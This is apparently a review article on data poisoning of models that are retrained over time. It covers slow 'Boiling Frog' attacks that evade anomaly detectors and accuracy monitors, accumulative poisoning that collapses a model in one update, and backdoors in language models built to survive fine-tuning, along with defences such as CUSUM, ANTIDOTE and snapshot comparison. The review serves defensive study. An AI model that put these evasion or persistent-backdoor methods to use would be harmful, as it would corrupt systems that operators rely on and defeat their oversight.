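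| Loss per round | One-point limit, previous version | One-point limit, fixed reference | CUSUM, fixed reference | CUSUM, previous version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | never | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.3 points | never | 4 | 3 | 11 |
| 0.2 points | never | 6 | 4 | never |
| 0.1 points | never | 11 | 7 | never |

Most of the improvement comes from comparing each version with a fixed reference instead of the last one. The running total then saves one to four rounds and helps most against slow attacks. None of these rules helps against a backdoor or any other attack that leaves measured accuracy unchanged.

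### The price when the world changes

An operator can make CUSUM more sensitive by lowering $k$ and $h$. If only noise with a standard error of 0.22 points moves the measured accuracy, the settings above would hardly ever cause a false alarm, while halving both would cause one about every 50 rounds. With the halved settings, CUSUM would detect the attacker who takes 0.3 points in round 2 instead of round 3, and the one who takes 0.1 in round 4 instead of round 7.

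These rates apply only if the operator knows the reference exactly. If the 95% comes from a single test on 10,000 messages, there is nearly a one-in-five chance that it is at least 0.2 points too high. An error like that would make the sum rise gradually even if nothing was wrong, so it is better to measure the reference on a much larger set than the one used each round.

Drift causes more trouble than noise. Suppose no one has poisoned the data, but spammers adopt a new style of writing that is harder for every filter to classify, and the best achievable accuracy falls to 94.5% and stays there. CUSUM adds 0.3 to its total every round and raises an alarm in round 4, while the more sensitive version raises one in round 2. The drop doesn't trigger either one-point limit. The operator then has to find out whether drift or an attacker caused the half-point drop, and can't tell from the total.

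Operators usually respond to such an alarm by setting a new reference. Unless they find the cause first, the baseline moves again and the alarm hasn't helped. If an operator reset the reference after every alarm, the attacker who takes 0.3 points a round would set off alarms in rounds 3, 6 and 9, but the filter would still be down to 92% after ten rounds.

Poison can still go unnoticed when the check keeps an old model as the reference and tests it on the same new messages as the candidate. Harder spam should lower both scores, but the old model also gets out of date. If drift lowers the old model's score by 0.4 points a round, while the candidate learns from recent mail and loses only 0.3 points a round to poison, the candidate will look better by 0.1 points after one round and by a full point after ten. A frozen test set has a related problem, because a filter can get worse at last year's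 spam for good reasons.

### Detectors that learn from what they let through

Some models, such as anomaly detectors, have no correct answers to be scored against. An anomaly detector learns what normal data look like and flags whatever differs too much. Because "normal" changes over time, operators retrain these detectors too, and they commonly leave out the records that the current detector flagged. This keeps out crude poisoning attempts but admits any change that is small enough, and after retraining, the next change is judged against the new version of normal.

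A simple case shows how far this can go. A detector flags any reading more than three standard deviations from the mean. Clean readings have a standard deviation of 10, so at first the limit is 30 units either side. Each week the operator retrains the detector on that week's unflagged readings. In the worst case for the operator, an attacker supplies a share $p$ of the readings and keeps them all just inside the current limit, balanced above and below the mean. If $s_0$ is the standard deviation of clean readings and $s_t$ the detector's estimate in week $t$, then, leaving aside the few clean readings that get flagged,

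$$s_{t+1}^2 = (1-p)\,s_0^2 + p\,(3s_t)^2$$

With $p = 0.1$, the limit goes from 30 to 40 in the first week, reaches 75 after ten weeks, and levels off near 90. The detector never accepted a reading that broke the rule in force at the time, but an operator who had written down the original 30 would see the limit double within five weeks. With $p = 0.05$, the limit levels off just below 40. If $p$ is greater than one ninth, the limit keeps growing indefinitely.

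#### The network-traffic experiments

The best-known experiments on this effect tried to hide floods of internet traffic from a detector. *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) reported the first results, and *ANTIDOTE* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) added a fuller study and a defence. Both used traffic from Abilene, an American backbone network with 12 hubs.

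The detector receives the volume of traffic on every link at five-minute intervals. It uses principal component analysis (PCA), a statistical method that finds the main patterns in which many quantities vary together. Four patterns were enough to describe most of Abilene's normal traffic. The detector splits each new set of measurements $y$ into a part $y_n$ that fits the four patterns and a remainder $y_a$, and raises an alarm if

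$$\lVert y_a \rVert^2 > Q$$

where $Q$ is a limit calculated from the training week. At the end of each week the operator retrains the detector from scratch on that week's traffic, without the measurements it flagged.

The attacker in these studies wants to get a denial-of-service attack, a flood of traffic meant to knock a victim offline, across the network unnoticed. The attacker controls one hub and can add traffic there, but can't remove other people's traffic or falsify the measurements. In the weeks before the attack, the attacker adds traffic along the planned route, which makes large swings there look ordinary. PCA is vulnerable to this because it defines normal traffic by whatever varies the most.

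In the one-week version, the researchers trained the detector on one week of real traffic and tested it on the next, simulating a flood on each of the 144 routes in every five-minute interval. In the 2008 results, the detector missed 4% of floods when trained on clean data. It missed twice as many when the attacker had raised traffic on the route's links by an average of 4%, and 24% when the increase was about 10%. The 2009 paper reports 3.67% for clean data and 28% for the 10% increase. An attacker could try again after a failed attempt, so even a 28% miss rate is a serious weakness. With 20% extra traffic, the detector did little better than random guessing. According to the 2008 abstract, using more than four patterns did not help.

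In the slow version, which the team named "Boiling Frog", the attacker raised traffic on the route by a constant percentage each week:

- With 5% growth a week, the detector missed half of all floods after three weeks.
- With 15% growth, it missed more than 70% after three weeks.
- With 1% or 2% growth, the attack took many weeks to reach the same level but was harder to notice, according to Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, an overview by some of the same researchers.

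The attacker needed about 18% extra traffic to reach 50% in a single week. Growth of 5% a week compounds to about 16% by the third week, so the final levels are not very different. The slow attacker's advantage is that no week differs much from the one before. This comparison is loose because the one-week test used real traffic and the slow test did not.

The detector kept the traffic it flagged out of the next training set, but this filter weakened with retraining. Under the three slower schedules, it flagged close to 5% of the added traffic every week, so about 95% of the poison went into training. At 15% growth, it flagged a fairly large share at first. After about a month of retraining on the rest, that share had fallen to the level of the slower schedules, even though the attacker was by then adding far more traffic.

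Rubinstein and colleagues ran the multi-week tests on simulated traffic that did not drift from week to week. Real Abilene traffic changed so much over six months that the detector did not work consistently even without an attacker. The researchers argue that steady traffic is an easy case for the detector, because under real drift it could not distinguish ordinary change from poisoning. Their argument is reasonable, but the 50% figure comes from a simulation, and poisoning might have reduced the detector's performance less on real traffic, where it was already unreliable.

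#### ANTIDOTE

The defence in the 2009 paper changes how the detector measures variation. Standard PCA looks for patterns with a large standard deviation, and a few extreme values can inflate a standard deviation enormously. ANTIDOTE looks for patterns with a large median absolute deviation (MAD):

$$\text{MAD} = 1.486 \times \operatorname{median}_i \bigl|\, r_i - \operatorname{median}_j (r_j) \,\bigr|$$

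Here the $r_i$ are the traffic measurements along a candidate pattern, and the factor 1.486 makes the result equal the standard deviation when the data follow a normal distribution. A median depends on the order of the values, so moving an extreme value further out does not change it. ANTIDOTE also replaces the alarm limit $Q$ with one based on medians and on a distribution that allows for more large values, because the remainders $y_a$ did not follow the normal distribution that the original limit assumed.

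In the three-standard-deviations example, an attacker who supplied 10% of the readings eventually stretched the limit from 30 to about 90. If the operator estimates the spread with the MAD and the clean readings are normally distributed, the limit rises to about 34 in the first week and then stops. The attacker's readings already count as extreme, so making them more extreme in later weeks doesn't raise the limit further.

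Rubinstein and colleagues report that ANTIDOTE performed almost as well as the original detector when nobody was poisoning the data. Under attack, it missed far fewer floods, kept more of the poison out of the training data, and protected nearly all routes. *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (Nelson, 2010), a thesis by a member of the team, likewise found that 10% extra traffic badly damaged the original detector's trade-off between missed floods and false alarms, but affected ANTIDOTE's only slightly. The thesis also shows that the original detector was weak on the routes between Chicago and Los Angeles even without poisoning, because its four patterns already absorbed most of the variation there. ANTIDOTE did not have that problem, although both detectors remained somewhat weak on one route through Washington. *Integrity Attack Case Study* (Joseph, Nelson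 and colleagues, 2019), a later account, also reports that ANTIDOTE raised fewer false alarms under poisoning.

Robust statistics have a limit called the breakdown point, the share of the data an attacker must control to change an estimate arbitrarily. For the median and the MAD, it is one half. The protection also applies to each training set separately. If an attacker could nudge most of the readings a little each week, the median would move with them, and a detector retrained only on the latest week would have no record of the total shift.

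### Why a water plant was harder to poison

*Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020) tested slow poisoning on a different kind of detector, one that watches for attacks on industrial equipment, and the poisoning at first largely failed. The detector was an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses sensor readings into fewer numbers and then tries to reconstruct the originals. It reconstructs familiar readings well and strange ones badly, so a large reconstruction error raises an alarm.

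The data came from a small working water-treatment plant in Singapore, built for security research. In one recorded attack, a false sensor reading makes a tank appear to be emptying, and the control system lets in water until the tank overflows. The study's attacker can falsify a sensor's readings and knows everything about the detector, including when the operator will retrain it. As in the network studies, the operator retrains only on data that raised no alarm. The poisoning counted as a success only if the detector also raised no alarms on normal readings.

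Kravchik and Shabtai tested ten attacks from the plant's records, and the poisoning could not conceal any of them at full strength. They then found weaker versions of four attacks that went undetected by a detector that modelled only two related readings. For three of the four, adding two more related readings to the model blocked the poisoning. The weakened fourth attack was small enough to stay below the alarm limit without any poisoning, and after the researchers halved that limit, the poisoning failed for that attack too.

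Several differences from the network experiments probably contributed to this result. Kravchik and Shabtai's main explanation is that the level in a tank depends on how much water flows in and out. A false level reading therefore conflicts with the flow readings, and the attacker has to train the detector to accept a combination of readings that never occurs. By contrast, traffic on one route of a backbone network can rise without much change elsewhere. Kravchik and Shabtai also suggest that their detector had too few adjustable parameters to accept the false readings without getting worse on genuine ones.

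The two detectors also treated old data differently, which is more relevant to the moving baseline. The network detector was retrained each week on only the latest traffic. The water-plant detector added new readings to its earlier training data, so clean records from before the attack continued to counteract the poison and served as a partial fixed reference. In tests on artificial signals, the amount of poison needed grew almost in proportion to the amount of training data. In one set of tests, the largest attack that could be hidden required more poisoned samples than there were clean ones.

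This seems to contradict the finding that about 250 documents can plant a backdoor in a language model, however much clean text surrounds them. The results probably differ because a backdoor's trigger rarely appears in clean text, so the model sees almost no examples of a different response to it. The water-plant attacker had to overturn a relationship that appeared repeatedly in the clean records.

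In the later paper *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2021) used the same two kinds of poisoning and reported that both were effective on artificial and real industrial data. The 2020 paper had also called them effective, but only for small attacks, so the two results may differ partly in emphasis. Both papers relied on particular methods of generating poison, and the failure of two methods is limited evidence that others would fail.

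The later paper also weakens the case for relying on extra sensors. Extra sensors helped in the earlier tests because the attacker controlled one reading and the others stayed accurate. But Kravchik and colleagues point out that related sensors tend to share a location and a level of protection, and often a supplier, so whoever can tamper with one can probably tamper with the rest. Duplicate sensors are a good defence against faults, which rarely affect all of them in the same way at once.

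An attacker faces a further difficulty in a live plant, because the equipment reacts to poisoned data. When a false reading reaches the control system, the system opens a valve or changes the speed of a pump, which alters the other readings. *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors* (Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) tested this on a simulated chemical plant called the Tennessee Eastman process. The paper found the simulated plant harder to poison than recorded data, since its reactions can expose the false readings or weaken their effect. Spam filters lack this protection because no physical law connects one user's labels to another's.

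## Can harm build up unseen and then appear in a single update?

If an attacker lowers accuracy a little in every round, anyone who kept the original score can add up the losses and detect the damage. But a model can also get worse in a way that accuracy doesn't measure. A test measures how the model answers with its present parameters, not how those answers will change when training next adjusts the parameters. For example, two versions of a spam filter could both score 95%, but the same batch of new mail could slightly improve one and ruin the other, more fragile version.

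If the operator accepts any accuracy above 94%, an attacker can push the filter toward a fragile state through any sequence of updates that keeps accuracy above 94%. A lower threshold allows more such sequences.

When the damage comes in one update, a monitor that tests the model after each update can only report it afterwards. Similarly, *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (2026) argues that once poisoned data have passed screening and entered the training of a model that predicts the results of an AI system's actions, harm may occur before anyone diagnoses the model.

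How much this delay matters depends on the pipeline. If the operator tests each retrained model before release, even a crude accuracy threshold will reject the one that collapses. The delay is dangerous in systems that learn while in service, such as a recommendation system that updates itself on each batch of user feedback, because people use the damaged model before the drop in accuracy is detected.

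### Where the best-known figure comes from

Pang, Yang and colleagues (2021) reported in *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data* that an image classifier lost only 1.3 points of accuracy over 1,000 poisoned updates, then fell from 82.09% to 27.66% in a single update. They measured accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes.

The figure comes from the paper's simulation of federated learning, in which participants keep their data on their own devices and send the operator proposed changes to the model's parameters. The attacker altered these proposed changes directly, which gives far more control than submitting false records. The paper's introduction nevertheless presents this as a result about real-time data, and the survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) also describes the attack as aimed at data streams.

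Pang and colleagues also ran tests in which the attacker altered the training pictures, and these are closer to the pipelines discussed so far. The losses were much smaller:

| What the attacker altered | Accuracy before the last batch | Accuracy after it | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model changes in federated learning; last batch clean | 82.09% | 27.66% | 54.4 |
| Pictures; last batch clean | 80.90% | 76.94% | 4.0 |
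| Pictures, including the last batch | 81.16% | 70.13% | 11.0 |
| The same, plus a setting of the training algorithm | 81.34% | 69.35% | 12.0 |
| The last batch only, with no build-up | 83.38% | 80.52% | 2.9 |

The last three rows use the largest alterations the researchers allowed. With smaller alterations, the loss after a build-up could be as low as 3.3 points. The setting in the fourth row is momentum, which carries part of each update into the next. Someone who only submits data can't change it. In further runs, which varied the altered share of each batch from 10% to 100%, the loss from the final update ranged from 1.9 to 12.4 points.

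So harm does build up even when the attacker can alter only data. This build-up made the same kind of final batch almost four times as harmful. But a loss of 11 points is much less severe than a collapse to 28%.

The attacker in all these tests could also see the model's parameters at every step and adjust the next batch accordingly. This is a fair assumption in federated learning, where the operator sends participants the current model. But a spammer who reports messages to a mail service sees only what the filter does with them, and doesn't control how the service batches or orders the reports. The 2021 results are therefore closer to a worst case than to an estimate of what an outsider could do.

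### How well hidden was the build-up?

The 2021 image-classification tests stopped the build-up if accuracy fell below a set level, such as 80% on CIFAR-10. The model started at 83.38%, so the hypothetical monitor allowed a drop of more than three percentage points. A later defence study gives better evidence on whether a stricter monitor would have caught the attack.

Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Model Dynamics for Accumulative Poisoning Discovery*, repeated the attack with altered pictures on a model that started at 86.3% accuracy. Their simulated monitor tracked the training loss, a measure of error on the training data that takes almost no computation. The attacker sent the final batch once the loss passed the monitor's limit, which took one poisoned batch when there was no defence. Accuracy was then 75.7%, and the final batch reduced it to 50.4%.

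A fall of more than ten points is visible. Clean training also lowered accuracy, from 86.3% to 84.4% over 100 batches, so a one-point limit would have raised false alarms. A limit of three or four points would have separated clean training from poisoning. It would also have caught a separate set of undefended runs in which the build-up was less obvious, with accuracy at 81.4% before the final batch and 51.3% after it.

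Such a limit works only if the operator tests accuracy after every batch and holds back the next batch until the result is in. The test set has 10,000 pictures and a training batch has 100, so the operator has to classify 100 test pictures for every training picture. An operator who tested only every tenth batch to save money would detect the drop in accuracy too late.

The final loss of 25 points in the 2023 results is about twice the largest loss in the 2021 image tests, so altered data alone can do serious damage in one update. But the build-up was far more visible in 2023. Zhu and colleagues also tried a federated version, in which the undefended model fell to about 70% within 100 updates, whereas the 2021 model had stayed above 82% for 1,000. How well the harm stays hidden seems to depend heavily on how the attacker balances stealth against damage.

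### Comparing the model with an older copy of itself

The defence that Zhu and colleagues propose looks at individual records. It gives each incoming record both to the current model and to a snapshot, a copy of the model saved much earlier, and measures how far their answers differ. They call the difference Memorization Discrepancy. If $p_{\text{old}}(c)$ and $p_{\text{now}}(c)$ are the probabilities that the two versions assign to class $c$, then

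$$D = \sum_c p_{\text{old}}(c)\,\ln\frac{p_{\text{old}}(c)}{p_{\text{now}}(c)}$$

$D$ is zero if the two versions agree exactly. Suppose an old spam filter gives a message an 80% probability of being spam. If the current filter gives 90%, $D$ is about 0.04. If it gives 30%, $D$ is about 0.53, which is large enough to justify examining the message more closely.

The method works because the attacker tunes each poisoned record to the model's current parameters, and the same alteration has a different effect on a model with other parameters. An older snapshot therefore responds to the record differently from the current model, while a very recent one responds in nearly the same way and reveals little. The current model and the older snapshot also disagree somewhat on clean records, because the model has learned since the snapshot, but usually less than on poisoned ones.

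Zhu and colleagues measured the average discrepancy for clean and poisoned pictures at different look-backs, counted in epochs (full passes through the training data). The next table shows their results for two of the three network designs they tested.

| Look-back in epochs | ResNet, clean | ResNet, poisoned | VGG-11, clean | VGG-11, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.33 |
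| 12 | 0.46 | 1.09 | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| 20 | 0.47 | 1.58 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| 24 | 0.53 | 1.43 | 1.32 | 1.25 |
| 28 | 0.73 | 4.02 | 1.98 | 3.65 |
| 36 | 2.46 | 4.10 | 5.70 | 14.54 |

On ResNet, poisoned pictures scored 1.7 times as high as clean ones with a look-back of 4 epochs and 5.5 times as high with 28. The ratio fell back to 1.7 at 36 epochs, probably because the snapshot had barely been trained and its outputs differed from the current model's on clean and poisoned pictures alike. On VGG-11, the measure hardly worked with look-backs of up to 24 epochs, and poisoned pictures mostly scored slightly lower than clean ones. An operator would have to find a suitable look-back for each model and would need pictures known to be poisoned to check it.

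Legitimate new data could also cause false alarms. When Zhu and colleagues gave the model pictures of house numbers, which it had never learned, these also produced higher discrepancies. The scores of poisoned pictures rose faster as the look-back increased, which helps to distinguish them from unfamiliar data, but a single unfamiliar dataset is a narrow test of ordinary drift.

### Compared with gradient clipping and adversarial training

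Two older defences don't try to identify the poison. Gradient clipping limits how far any batch can move the model. The gradient $g$ is the list of parameter adjustments that a batch calls for, and if its length exceeds a limit $c$, the operator shrinks it:

$$g \;\rightarrow\; g \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{c}{\lVert g \rVert}\right)$$

The model in the 2021 headline result used clipping with a loose limit of 10. With a limit of 1, accuracy after the same attack was about 70%, and with a limit of 0.1 it was 81%. Somewhat stronger versions of the attack still reduced the most tightly clipped model's accuracy to 76.6%. Clipping is better at stopping one crude batch than a long series of small harmful updates, each of which can stay under the limit. Pang and colleagues also found that tight clipping slows learning.

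Adversarial training, in the form tested here, slightly alters every incoming picture so that the model finds its label easier to learn, which should undo the attacker's changes. The method of Zhu and colleagues makes the same correction, but stops as soon as a picture's discrepancy is below a limit. Their CIFAR-10 results, all from a starting accuracy of 86.3%, were as follows:

| Defence | After 100 clean batches | After the build-up | After the final batch | Seconds per batch |
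|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.4% | 75.7% | 50.4% | 0.02 |
| Gradient clipping | 86.2% | 79.7% | 75.1% | 0.03 |
| Adversarial training | 77.2% | 80.1% | 75.3% | 0.37 |
| Snapshot comparison | 84.7% | 81.2% | 77.3% | 0.32 |

Every defence prevented the collapse, but none kept the model near its original accuracy. Snapshot comparison did best under attack, but its lead over clipping was 2.2 points here, 1.6 on a harder set with 100 classes, and only 0.5 on the house numbers. Adversarial training lowered accuracy by nine points with no attacker present, so few operators would leave it on. *Online AutoML* (2026) reports high scores for adversarial training on data streams from connected devices, but it tested flipped labels and added noise, neither of which sets the model up to collapse in a later update.

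Clipping looks like the better choice for most operators. It was the best of the four on clean CIFAR-10 data and took less than a tenth of the time of snapshot comparison. But it may have scored well on clean data partly because the model learned less. The clean batches in this test contained nothing new that the model needed to learn, whereas an operator who retrains to keep up with drift needs the model to change.

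Snapshot comparison is also hard to tune. A strict limit let through 12.5% of poisoned pictures but reduced accuracy, while a lenient one let through 87.5%. At the setting used in the main CIFAR-10 tests, 28% of clean samples also met the condition for correction. Using a snapshot from epoch 30 instead of epoch 20, without adjusting the limit, lowered accuracy after the final batch from 77.3% to 63.6%. Adjusting the limit recovered most of the lost accuracy.

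The limit also has to rise over time, because the current model keeps moving away from the snapshot. On CIFAR-10 the limit was $0.5 + 0.02m$ for batch number $m$. That works for a three-batch attack, like the one on the defended models on this dataset. After the 1,000 updates of the 2021 attack, the same formula would give a limit of 20.5, which is higher than any average in the table above and would let almost everything through. The operator would have to re-estimate the limit on trusted data during the updates, or take a newer snapshot, which might already be poisoned.

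### An attacker who knows about the comparison

An attacker who knows about the snapshot can try to produce poison that both versions of the model answer similarly. Zhu and colleagues tested this by having the attacker put increasing weight on keeping the discrepancy between the two versions' answers low. With no weight on it, the final batch lowered accuracy by 30 points. At the three higher settings, it lowered accuracy by 21, 11 and 5 points.

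Evading the measure thus made the poison weaker. But the researchers ran this test only on the undefended model. They don't report how much of the weaker poison would have passed the discrepancy limit, so the results don't show how much damage such an attacker could do to a defended model. If the setting that caused the 21-point drop already let the poison pass the limit, the defence would be of little use against an attacker who knew about it.

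They also tried attackers who had only an older copy of the model on which to prepare their poison. The defended model then ended at 78% to 80%, slightly better than the 77.3% it kept against an attacker with full access. This still assumes the attacker has some version of the model.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the collapse under stricter monitoring or with a less informed attacker. Newer studies cover related problems, mostly in continual learning, where a model learns from successive portions of data without revisiting earlier ones.

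*Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who never sees the model and can corrupt only one portion of the data, using ordinary effects such as blur. In one set of tests on 100 classes of pictures, the attack reduced final accuracy from 48.8% to about 39% or 40% with one learning method, but by only one or two points with another. The operator's validation accuracy looked reasonable because the validation pictures came from the same corrupted portion. However, the attacker had to corrupt much of that portion, such as every picture in half of its classes, which would be difficult in a large shared training store.

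Their defence compares the model's internal responses before and after each portion, and discards the update if the change is unusually large. It detected 80% of attacks that corrupted every class in a portion and 60% of those that corrupted half of the classes. Overall, it classified 92.3% and 86.2% of portions correctly, respectively. A detector that never raised an alarm would have been right 92% of the time, because 92% of the portions were clean.

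Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, also compare successive states of the model. They assume the attacker knows both the model and the data. They poisoned 10 of 100 portions of the data. On the larger of two image tests, accuracy remained "deceptively stable", while their score, calculated from the two most recent updates, rose sharply at every attack. The score flagged all the attacks in both tests.

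These attacks were rare and strong, which suits the method. It raises an alarm when the score is well above its recent average, so an attacker who increased the poison gradually might raise the average too. Hu and Duan also prove that if an attacker poisons a constant share of all portions and shifts the data in a chosen direction, in some cases no method of the kind they study can guarantee that the model will learn correctly. This is because the poison looks statistically the same as a legitimate change in the data. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) seeks guarantees against attackers who adapt during training, and notes that the closest earlier work assumed all the poison was in place from the start.

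An attacker can also tamper with a model before the operator receives it. *Defending Against Dormant Poisoning Attacks Across Language and Multimodal Agents* (2026) describes models that appear safe at release but become harmful after the user fine-tunes them on innocent data, such as school mathematics problems. As in the 2021 headline test, the data that trigger the damage are clean, so inspecting them would not reveal the attack. The paper's defence previews each update and adds a penalty if it would weaken safe behaviour that the operator has chosen to preserve. This avoids the delay of an alarm raised after the update, but only for behaviour the operator thought to include.

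## How does poison pass from one training round to the next?

Each new version of a model depends on earlier rounds. It may train on records collected long ago, start from the current version's weights (its learned parameters), or train on data that the current version labelled or influenced. An attacker's records can therefore still affect a model trained months after the attacker has stopped.

### Records kept in the training store

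In a hypothetical pipeline, 100 poisoned records arrive every round and filters catch 90, so ten enter the training store. If the operator never deletes anything, the store holds 120 poisoned records after 12 rounds. If records expire after four rounds, it never holds more than 40, because each new batch of ten replaces an old one.

If each round adds 10,000 clean records and ten poisoned ones, the poisoned share of the stored data stays at about 0.1%, but the number of poisoned records reaches 250 by round 25. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents were enough to create a backdoor.

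Deleting training records after a set number of rounds limits how many poisoned records build up, but it also removes the clean records from before the attack. With a four-round limit, none of those clean records are left by the fourth poisoned round. The water-plant detector was hard to poison partly because it kept its old data.

The benefit of keeping old data depends on how often the attacker strikes. Hu and Duan tested iCaRL, a method that keeps a small memory of past examples and mixes them into each new round. Against rare attacks, iCaRL did better than EWC, which has no memory and instead penalises changes to parameters that mattered earlier, because the clean examples in iCaRL's memory limited the poison's effect on the model. Against frequent attacks, iCaRL did significantly worse than the methods without a memory, which Hu and Duan attribute to its lack of a penalty on parameter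 changes. A memory that fills up during a long attack presumably also contains a good deal of poison.

### Weights carried over from the last version

Fine-tuning the current version of a model is much faster than training a new one from scratch. Li, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models*, cite an image classifier that takes an hour to fine-tune and more than six days to train from scratch. But the fine-tuned version starts with whatever the old one learned from poisoned data, even if the operator has since deleted the poisoned records.

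One of the proofs by Hu and Duan uses a model with a single parameter, which shows how this works. Let $e_t$ be the parameter's error after round $t$, and $\Delta_t$ the error it would have if it followed that round's poisoned data completely. Leaving out random noise,

$$e_t = c\,e_{t-1} + (1-c)\,\Delta_t$$

where $c$, between 0 and 1, is how firmly the operator holds the model to its previous state. Suppose $c = 0.8$ and the attacker pushes with $\Delta = 1$ every round. The error is 0.2 after one round and 0.67 after five. If the attacker then stops, the error shrinks by a fifth each round and is down to 0.22 after five clean rounds.

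If a more cautious operator set $c = 0.95$, the error would be only 0.23 after the five poisoned rounds. Five clean rounds later it would still be 0.18, because a higher $c$ also slows recovery. An attacker doesn't need to poison every round. With $c = 0.8$, poisoning one round in five keeps the error moving between 0.12 and 0.30 indefinitely.

#### Backdoors that fade

A real network has millions of parameters and doesn't forget everything at the same speed, so only experiments can show how long a backdoor lasts. Li, Bhagoji and colleagues planted backdoors in classifiers of handwritten digits and small colour pictures by poisoning 10% of one round's training data. They then repeatedly fine-tuned the classifiers on clean data that drifted slightly. The digits, for example, rotated by another four degrees with every update. Without updates, 15 of these rotations would have lowered accuracy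 on the digits from 99% to 46%.

The team tried three types of backdoor. When planted in the initial model, each worked at least 99% of the time at first, then weakened gradually under clean updates. Ordinary accuracy stayed level throughout, so it didn't show that a backdoor was present or disappearing.

The paper also proves, for a simpler class of models than neural networks, that enough clean training removes a backdoor. In the proof, the number of training steps rises with the share of poisoned data and falls with a higher learning rate (the size of each adjustment). In the experiments, a well-chosen learning rate also made the networks forget the backdoor faster, with almost no overhead.

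These results are reassuring for an operator whose attacker poisons the training only once. Li, Bhagoji and colleagues define a backdoor's survival as the number of updates after the poisoning stops during which it still works more than half the time. They also report that a backdoor lasts longer if the attacker keeps poisoning the updates. An attacker who poisons repeatedly only needs to restore the backdoor as fast as it fades.

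Guo, Kumar and Tourani (2024) also saw backdoors fade in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning*. They trained an image classifier on five pairs of classes in turn and planted three ordinary backdoors along with the first pair. In their example, the trigger at first made the model label a dog as a cat, but after training on two or three more pairs, the model recognised the dog again. But the three backdoors' average success rates across all five stages were still 73% to 75%, although these averages include the early stages, when the backdoors were newly planted.

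#### Backdoors that last

Backdoors designed to persist did better in the same tests, with average success rates of 90% and 92%. To create them, the attacker had to interfere with the training procedure, either by running malicious code in every stage or by controlling one stage completely. Someone who only submits records can't do this, so the results matter more to an operator who downloads models or training code from strangers.

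Such backdoors can survive because later training leaves some parts of a network almost unchanged. Guo and colleagues picked 200 neurons that were important for the first pair of classes and tracked them through training on the next four pairs. Their weights changed by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.36 for 200 neurons chosen at random.

The backdoor planted in a single stage also lowered ordinary accuracy by about 4% to 5% in three of the four groups of tests. Guo and colleagues call the drop minimal, but it would exceed the one-point limit in the spam-filter example. An operator would notice it only by comparing the model with a clean one or with an old score, and someone who has just downloaded a model may have neither.

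Studies of other models found the same difference between ordinary and purpose-built backdoors. According to *Flatness-aware Sequential Learning Generates Resilient Backdoors* (2024), fine-tuning can easily make a model forget a backdoor unless the attacker has trained the model to keep it. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2025) tested three small language models with a backdoor whose trigger made them refuse to answer. After release, a user unaware of the backdoor fine-tuned each model on clean examples of the task the attacker had poisoned (judging whether a film review is positive), and then on programming and mathematics. The table shows how often the trigger worked in two of the models.

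| Model and type of backdoor | At release | After clean training on the same task | After programming and mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, ordinary | 46% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, edited into the weights | 53% | 54% | 52% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, built to last | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, ordinary | 87% | 4% | 2% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, edited into the weights | 49% | 53% | 55% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, built to last | 100% | 100% | 100% |

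Clean training was less effective on the third and smallest model, which has half a billion parameters. An ordinary backdoor in that model still worked 70% of the time after the first stage.

The 100% figures in the last column depend partly on how the user trained the model. While teaching it programming and mathematics, the user also replayed clean film reviews so it wouldn't forget the old task. In a run on the Qwen model without the reviews, the lasting backdoor's success fell to 67%, and accuracy on reviews was 81% instead of 88%. The attacker had designed the backdoor so that practising the clean task would also reinforce it, which means that measures to protect a model's old skills can protect a backdoor too.

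The finding that a memory of clean examples defends against poison applies only to poison that makes the model worse at ordinary inputs. Clean examples can't correct a backdoor that leaves those inputs unaffected, because they never contain its trigger.

The lasting backdoor also reduced the Qwen model's accuracy. After all the training, the backdoored model scored 88% on reviews and 41% on mathematics, while a model with no backdoor scored 94% and 59%. The two smaller models showed no comparable loss, so an operator couldn't count on a drop in accuracy to reveal a backdoor.

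#### Damage that spreads to other rounds

Poison in one round can also harm what the model learned in clean rounds. The most harmful attack in the study by Pawlak and colleagues blurred every picture in half of one portion's classes. The model learned to tell the classes apart by blur instead of content, which distorted how it classified other pictures.

The experiment compared two ways of training on the same ten classes with the same corruption. The model either saw all the data together or learned two classes at a time without returning to earlier ones. Each table cell gives final accuracy without the poison, then with it.

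| Training | Classes learned earlier | Poisoned classes | Classes learned later |
|---|---|---|---|
| All data together | 93.4% → 93.8% | 93.6% → 46.2% | 92.4% → 92.7% |
| Two classes at a time | 62.3% → 43.8% | 50.2% → 41.9% | 63.9% → 50.2% |

The damage stayed in the poisoned classes when the model trained on all the data at once, but classes from clean stages lost 14 to 19 points when it learned in stages. An operator who retrains from scratch on the whole data store would probably avoid most of this spill-over, though the model would still do badly on the poisoned classes as long as the poisoned records remain.

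A memory of 2,000 clean examples also stopped the spill-over, with accuracy on the unpoisoned classes changing by no more than half a point. Pawlak and colleagues call this protection unrealistic because only one portion in their tests was poisoned, so the memory was certain to be clean when the attack came. If poisoning is repeated, the memory may already contain poisoned examples.

Blurring 80% of the pictures in the affected classes did far less harm than blurring all of them, presumably because the model could still learn from the sharp pictures what the classes looked like. Poisoning the first portion of the training data did the most lasting damage, since all later training built on it. But operators usually have more control over their initial training data than over what arrives later.

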